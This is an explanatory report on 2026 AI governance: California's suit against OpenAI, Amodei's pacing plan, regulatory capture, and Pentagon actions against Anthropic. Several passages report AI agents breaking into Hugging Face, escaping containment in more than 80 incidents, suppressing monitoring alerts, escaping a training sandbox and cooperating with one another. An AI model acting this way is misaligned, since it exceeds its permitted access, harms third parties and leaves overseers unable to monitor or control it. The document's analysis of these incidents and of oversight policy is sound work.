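The incidents provide almost no evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction. No agent tried to injure anyone. Many more things would have to happen for a computer break-in to lead to extinction, such as AI gaining control over weapons, disease or essential infrastructure, and people failing to stop it. METR did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances, because that was outside the agreed scope.

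The incidents disprove the old objection that an AI system would never work against its makers' wishes unless someone told it to. They are also slight evidence against the idea that separate AI systems would keep each other in check, because these agents cooperated readily. Both points are relevant to the risk of human extinction, but neither makes extinction likely. The case for that risk still consists mainly of arguments about systems much more capable than today's, and experts disagree about those arguments.

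Huang's complaint about science is strongest here, because no experiment could safely test the prediction. But calling an untested prediction a hoax implies deceit, and Trump offered no evidence of any. Calling it speculative would have been much easier to defend.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack. He had opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. Bonta accuses the defendants of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking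 risks*, 2026).

The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had told the public about only 27, Xinhua reported. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes the incidents as escapes from containment. If the figure is accurate, the Hugging Face incident was the worst of many rather than an isolated accident. The public record would also understate how often agents misbehave, which matters for anyone who relies on that record to argue that the danger is small. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

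The suit relies on two general laws rather than an AI statute. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived people with its promises about safety. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted only the 80 or so incidents, the penalties would total about $400,000. That is a trivial amount for OpenAI, so the changes to its practices and the loss of profits matter far more.

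California's claims are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the framing. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that the company takes misalignment seriously and has strengthened its safeguards since July.

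## Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development and the executives who backed it

Trump's posts largely responded to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei had published two days earlier. In the week before it appeared, several people at the leading AI companies had said publicly that they were frightened.

### The week before the essay

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on September 8. He wrote that the developers of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he accused both companies of prioritizing their race against each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the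 dangers of AI development* (2026). Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune, who complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Because he left without that equity, his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing, though it could still be wrong.

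Two senior colleagues backed him by name the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors at a task, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones.

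Hubinger's 10% figure is a personal judgment. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but argued that ignoring them would be reckless. The admission that there is no plan is more informative than the number, because Hubinger is one of the people responsible for making a plan.

Days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also warned that AI was entering a frightening phase that people might not be able to control. OpenAI then delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, partly because of a critical cybersecurity threshold, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). This was a much smaller step than the one Amodei was about to propose, because a company that delays a launch can still use the model itself and train the next one.

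### Why Amodei changed his mind

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back. In September, however, he wrote in a personal capacity that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

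Over the summer, before Amodei's plan, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter called for preparations that would let the industry slow down if it had to, while Amodei wanted the industry to start slowing down.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. He thought companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Outsiders could not easily check his account of AI's progress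 in September because most of the evidence was inside the companies.

His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, in which he thought OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He warned against treating it as one company's failure and wanted every frontier company to respond as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

Amodei's two reasons depend on each other. The July attack was evidence of misalignment but not of the capability to cause a catastrophe, and his claim that progress is accelerating is meant to show that this capability could arrive soon. If capabilities instead grow slowly, there is much less reason for a slowdown now, because companies would have time to fix the misalignment without one.

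### What the extra time would be for

An open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" He wrote that studying the alignment of 2023 models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking.

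Amodei considers current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when companies don't. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also wanted time for the public to discuss how society should use the technology.

This is a better answer than supporters of a pause had in 2023, but if researchers learned little from the weak models of 2023, they may learn more from the models of 2028 than from today's, and the same argument would favor waiting until then to slow down. Amodei could reply that models become more dangerous as they become more useful to study, so the best time to slow down is when they can misbehave in interesting ways but can't yet cause a catastrophe. That is plausible, but nobody knows how long that period lasts or whether a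 year or two of research would be enough. Hubinger's remark suggests that Anthropic needs more time but doesn't indicate how much.

The benefit also depends on companies spending the time on safety. A company that releases models more slowly could have the same researchers work on making the next one more capable. Amodei recognized that pacing could become "an empty exercise", and he put outside verification first in his plan.

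### The three steps

Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order and that some might be much harder than others.

| Step | Who would have to act | What was binding in September 2026 | What Anthropic did at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company, and governments to make it compulsory | Only Anthropic's public promise | Committed to it alone |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies, with government support | Nothing | Called for it |
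| Global coordination | The United States and other democracies, together with authoritarian governments | Nothing | Called for it |

Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a company. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. He conceded that Anthropic's own safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, could not do the same job because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) read this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

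Anthropic had already asked for some of this in June 2026. Its framework *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law requiring frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. California and New York already required developers to publish safety frameworks and information about their models' risks. The September plan added continuous access from the inside, which Anthropic promised to give without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

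Under democratic coordination, companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". "Unchecked" probably means that a company could move faster if evaluators had confirmed its safeguards. Amodei defined pacing similarly, as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models and having third parties confirm it.

Global coordination was the vaguest part of the plan. Amodei left it to democratic governments, which, unlike Anthropic, can negotiate treaties. They were to attempt it "to the extent this is possible" and to take seriously how hard it would be to verify that everyone complied. Amodei still had the doubts about authoritarian states that he had in January.

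Little of this resembles the ruinous regulation that Trump described on September 14. Evaluators would cost a company some money and reduce its secrecy, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But a strict limit on the speed of AI development could seriously hurt companies that have promised investors rapid growth, so Trump's worry about bankruptcy would have some force if a government imposed one. Amodei's outline of the plan did not include a figure for the limit.

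### What Altman and Musk endorsed

Musk posted "Dario is right" on X. He then reminded readers of his own past warnings and repeated his view that human-level AI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons, Gibson reported. The posts endorsed Amodei's diagnosis but did not commit xAI to admitting evaluators, accepting a limit or delaying a model.

Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing its development of AI. OpenAI went further in September, when it says it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman also told the UN Security Council that month that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, which is close to the coordination Amodei wanted.

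The three executives agreed that AI was moving too fast for safety work to keep up, but they had not agreed on a plan. Trump nevertheless responded as if they were all asking for the same strong regulation.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also agreed with Amodei within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post hostile to the essay. Microsoft published a code of conduct on September 14. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had sided with Trump on stage that day, was the most prominent executive to disagree with Amodei.

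### Antitrust law and the question of who decides

US competition law limits coordination between companies. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to improve their products more slowly, a court might well treat the agreement as a cartel, even if their reasons were good. Joint safety standards are less legally risky, since many industries write them. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

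An earlier paper, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause some of their work whenever a model fails. The developer would notify the others, they would pause related work too, and everyone would resume once adequate precautions were in place. The pause could be voluntary, by agreement between companies, or required by law. Alaga and Schuett thought the idea was promising but named antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

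A legal duty would mostly solve that problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with each other. It would also apply to companies that refuse to join and hope to overtake the ones that do. But it requires a willing government, so Trump's rejection of new rules hurt this part of the plan most. Anthropic could admit evaluators without anyone's permission, but a shared limit on the pace of development needed either a new law or some assurance that the Justice Department would not sue.

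Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, raised a more basic objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and that regulation can change those incentives. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

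Karpf is right that a pace set by the leading companies would suit them, but his objection is weaker against the parts of the plan that Amodei wanted governments to impose. Amodei also later moved closer to Karpf's position. By the end of November, Amodei was warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

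### The evaluators at Anthropic

Four days after the essay, the blogger SE Gyges criticized the one step that Anthropic had already promised to take. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was not, because it was too close to the company, it had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges thought METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

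On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. By then Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

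Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto the conclusions they published. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that access was not enough and that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also mattered.

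METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5, and they are the best available test of Gyges' objections. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's account of the risks from automated AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which the company had not concluded. METR would probably not have published that if it were merely doing Anthropic a favor. The finding also gives some outside support to Amodei's claim that AI was starting to speed up AI research by the summer.

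The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less encouraging. The evaluators disclosed that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. That is a fair reason, and perhaps an unavoidable one in a report on speeding up AI research. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

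Gyges was therefore too pessimistic about METR's willingness to disagree, but right that it lacked a bank supervisor's authority. Bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot remove them, while METR was at Anthropic by invitation. Evaluators at one company also cannot verify what its competitors are doing. Embedded evaluators would provide the verification Amodei had in mind only if there were a law or similar arrangements at every frontier company.

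### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

It was unclear how fast was too fast until late November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to measure progress. He called for industry-wide limits based on perplexity and published OpenAI's own scores, according to Constantin and to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

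Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. For a passage of $N$ pieces $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Companies would have to use the same passages, and split them up in the same way, for their scores to be comparable.

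On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a plan based on this idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

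As Constantin pointed out, they did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that did not. Critics could find the same gaps in Amodei's outline, and they are hard to fill. A perplexity score does not by itself show how a model compares with a person at hacking or research, so someone would have to decide which score is dangerous. The measure could also miss progress, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its agents kept improving.

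The two companies also differed in what they wanted to limit. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress, while OpenAI proposed limits on the capability level that models reach. Under OpenAI's scheme, a company could reach the threshold as fast as it liked but would then have to wait until its safeguards were good enough. Under a pure speed limit, it would never have to stop, but it would have to go slowly even far below any dangerous level. The two limits could be combined, and OpenAI's condition about safeguards is similar in spirit to Amodei's condition about outside confirmation.

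On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a federal law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and would pace frontier AI development more generally. Amodei still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time. He wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

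In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that the proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Even companies that wanted limits had trouble agreeing on one. Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* cast doubt on whether all the frontier developers could agree on how to pace AI together.

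## Why AI companies would ask to be regulated

Trump asked in his afternoon post when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. Big companies have often asked to be regulated, though usually under rules they expected to be able to survive. Vance suggested the same day that AI companies might want regulation because it would help them.

### Vance's "Trojan horse"

Vance told reporters on September 14 that there were "obviously risks to AI" as well as benefits. He said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not name the companies or explain what they hoped to gain, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

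The rest of Vance's answer was more open to regulation than that phrase suggests. Although Trump had dismissed the need for new rules that morning, Vance said the administration was concerned about AI development and wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China. Asked whether Congress or the White House should lead, he said that ideally they would agree on any rules, so that the rules would last. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) also quotes him as saying, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything."

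At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it is for the benefit of the people or "for the benefit of the incumbent". On another occasion, he said the biggest risk from AI is a "hyper-monopolist" that dominates the technology and influences the government, according to Newsquawk's *US VP Vance says we are trying to lower interest rates*.

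In late September, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Vance said that developers should take responsibility for their products instead of asking for regulation. He wanted to rely first on competition and product liability law, and to add to them if they failed. But he called hacking the most obvious harmful use of frontier models so far, and said regulations "can actually make us safer" if they are careful and deliberate, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). Within days he compared the push for AI rules to governments' response to COVID-19, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026).

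Trump implied that regulation would destroy the companies, and Vance implied that it would protect them. The same rule can't do both to the same company. But Trump wrote that regulation would ruin the companies "if strongly implemented", so executives could ask for strict rules in public and expect lenient ones in practice. Neither Trump nor Vance made that argument, although some Republicans in Congress shared their suspicion. A reader commenting on sundance's blog post came closer, with the theory that wealthy companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford.

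### The capture argument, step by step

Economists call this regulatory capture, which happens when firms turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. In the best-known account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can get the state to subsidize it, hinder new competitors, restrict substitute products, and fix prices. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where trucks were less of a threat to railroads.

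David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, applied the idea to AI in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. His charge needs four premises:

1. Complying with a rule costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so the rule hurts small companies most.
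2. Large companies gain more from having fewer competitors than they spend on compliance.
3. Large companies can shape the rules, because they have experts and lobbyists, while the people who lose out are numerous and each lose only a little.
4. The companies exaggerate the danger in order to get the rules.

Good evidence shows that compliance costs can favor large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly benefiting Google and Facebook.

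It is less clear that frontier AI companies would gain by keeping small companies out. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to develop, and only five to ten American firms make them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The cost of training is already a large barrier to entry, and the competitors Anthropic worries about most, such as OpenAI and Google, can afford any plausible compliance department. Amodei also replied to Sacks that harming start-ups made no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. That is a fair point about start-ups that buy Claude, but it doesn't address those that might later compete with it.

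Large AI companies can shape rules. In 2024, Anthropic supported SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, only after revisions it had helped influence, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Even then, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote only that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

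The claim about exaggeration needs separate evidence, because people can profit from warning about a real danger. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they sold liquor on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists insincere or show whether the ban was a good idea.

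### Meatpackers, Facebook and Altman

Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act in June 1906, months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with its account of Chicago's slaughterhouses. The large packers already had some federal inspection, which they needed to sell meat in Europe, and an official stamp could help win back frightened customers. But they fought provisions in Senator Albert Beveridge's bill that would have charged packers for inspection and required dates on cans. They won on both, and taxpayers covered the cost of inspection, initially $3 million a year.

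The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the big meatpackers were "warm friends of regulation", especially when it mainly affected their many small competitors. Kolko overstates their enthusiasm, given how hard they fought Beveridge's version. They largely got inspection on the terms they wanted, though the public also benefited from having its meat inspected.

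Facebook had less success, which shows that a company that asks for regulation can't be sure of controlling what it gets. In March 2019, a year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of its users' data, Mark Zuckerberg used a *Washington Post* op-ed to call for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. He wanted more countries to adopt privacy laws like the GDPR, which Facebook already had to follow in Europe. Congress passed no general privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers to fine Facebook $5 billion that July. In 2022, the European Union adopted a law on online content that puts the heaviest duties on the largest platforms.

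Altman asked for much more in his Senate testimony of May 2023. He proposed safety standards, independent audits, and a federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. He also said the law should not hold back smaller companies and open-source developers. OpenAI did not get the agency, and its later conduct makes the request look less firm. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI law. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, though Musk endorsed it. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous".

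Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have found licensing easier to support when Congress was unlikely to enact it. Either way, a general call for regulation is weak evidence of a company's motives, because the company gives up almost nothing by making it. The meatpackers' dispute over fees and dates is much stronger evidence of what they wanted.

### Who would pay and who would be covered

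Of the requests in September 2026, embedded evaluators had the clearest cost. Anthropic and Accenture, its first partner for this, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $200 million a year, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That money is for building up a new field, and evaluating a smaller company should cost much less. If a law required every company to spend $200 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would have to spend 40% of it, and the law would be very effective at driving out small competitors.

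*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic was paying Accenture directly, though Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. The packers also preferred public money. Anthropic has a better reason, since an evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has an incentive to be lenient. Accenture was also already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but the relationship still fits that standard awkwardly. METR relies on donors, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

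Anthropic's proposals would mostly spare small companies. Its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* excludes start-ups and very small companies, based on revenue or spending on research and development. California legislators similarly narrowed the state's frontier AI act so that only large frontier developers have to publish safety frameworks, according to a State Assembly analysis. Amodei has cited that law and New York's RAISE Act, which both have a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, as examples of how to protect smaller companies. Both laws also apply only to model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered computing providers and auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

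These exemptions are hard to reconcile with a plan to crush start-ups, but Lawfare noted that start-ups dispute that the thresholds protect them. One possible reason is that a company that crosses a threshold takes on new duties just as it becomes a serious competitor. A revenue threshold can also miss a well-funded laboratory that trains a dangerous model before it sells anything. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover that laboratory, but it would also cover the new company most likely to challenge Anthropic.

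### Liability, state laws and sincere fear

A company might also want regulation to protect it from lawsuits. In American negligence cases, complying with a safety law usually helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win, so a company would benefit greatly from a federal law that made compliance a complete defense. Amodei rejected that idea in November, writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He agreed with Vance about keeping product liability, but thought it insufficient without regulation.

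Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal was more convenient for a large company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that it specified preemption of state laws far more fully than the tests, danger thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depended on. If preemption came quickly and the tests came late or never, a company would face fewer rules than before. OpenAI's proposal therefore fits Vance's suspicion much better than Anthropic's proposals do. But Anthropic did propose testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, and such a system could become an expensive barrier to entry.

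Decent evidence suggests that the fear is sincere. Amodei recommended regulation to the Senate in July 2023, when Anthropic was a young company well behind OpenAI and had no dominant position to protect. Coxon gave up his equity before issuing his warning. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, but Mowshowitz thought that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

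Even if AI companies are sincere, the rules they ask for may not be good. Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine but still opposed self-regulation, noting that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. People tend to be convinced by arguments that suit their employer, so they need not be lying when they make them.

### Why a company may want a rule but not slow down alone

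An AI company might keep racing even if its executives think AI is moving too fast, although a common reply to them is that they can simply slow down. In a simplified example with invented numbers, two companies share a market worth $20 billion a year. If they move at the same speed, each earns $10 billion. If one races while the other slows down, the racer earns $16 billion and the other earns $4 billion. Each company that races also adds a risk of a serious accident, which costs both companies an average of $4 billion a year in lawsuits and lost customers.

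| Annual result, in billions of dollars | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 0, B: 12 |
| **A races** | A: 12, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns $2 billion more by racing. The same is true for B, so both race and earn $2 billion each, although they would earn $10 billion each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

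Now suppose a law fines any company $3 billion a year for racing. Racing against a slow competitor now earns $9 billion instead of $12 billion, which is less than the $10 billion from slowing down. Racing against another racer loses $1 billion, which is worse than earning nothing. Both companies therefore slow down, neither pays the fine, and each is $8 billion better off than before. A company in this position could ask for a fine on its own behavior and keep racing until the law passed without contradicting itself. Amodei described this advantage when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

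A rule that would badly hurt a company if no other company followed it can benefit every company when it applies to all of them. This is a better answer to Trump than any of the historical precedents. It also explains why companies would exempt small start-ups but insist on covering their strongest competitors.

But the example also works if racing doesn't endanger the public. Suppose accidents never happen, and racing instead costs each racer an extra $4 billion a year for chips and electricity. If both companies raced, they would earn $6 billion each, and if both went slowly, they would still earn $10 billion each. Each would still be tempted to race. They would want the same law, but only to save money, and their customers would get slower progress and no extra safety. Whether a law to slow AI development protects the public or works like a cartel depends on how dangerous the race is,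 which the companies' willingness to accept the law does not show.

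## The government's existing powers and their use against Anthropic

Trump claimed on September 14 that the government already had enough power over AI companies and had used it to stop Anthropic. Two actions against the company are on record. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models because officials thought their safeguards were too easy to bypass.

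### The dispute over military use

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

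In the fall of 2025, officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the Pentagon use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar clause mandatory in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

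The government reasonably objected that elected officials and their appointees are accountable for how the country fights, while a software company is not. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, argued that a company can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a security threat.

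On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Amodei refused on February 26.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out, but did not name a crime. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

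### Two designations in two courts

A supply-chain risk designation is a Pentagon finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the supplier's role in defense work. Hegseth issued two against Anthropic on March 3, under different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts and sued in both on March 9.

The older law, from 2010, covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin struck down the designation under this law on August 27. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not, because a deployed model does not change and the company has no access to it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future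 version.

Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" to a contract, and in April officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its Mythos model. She concluded that the administration had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order a general boycott. She barred agencies from carrying out Trump's ban but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

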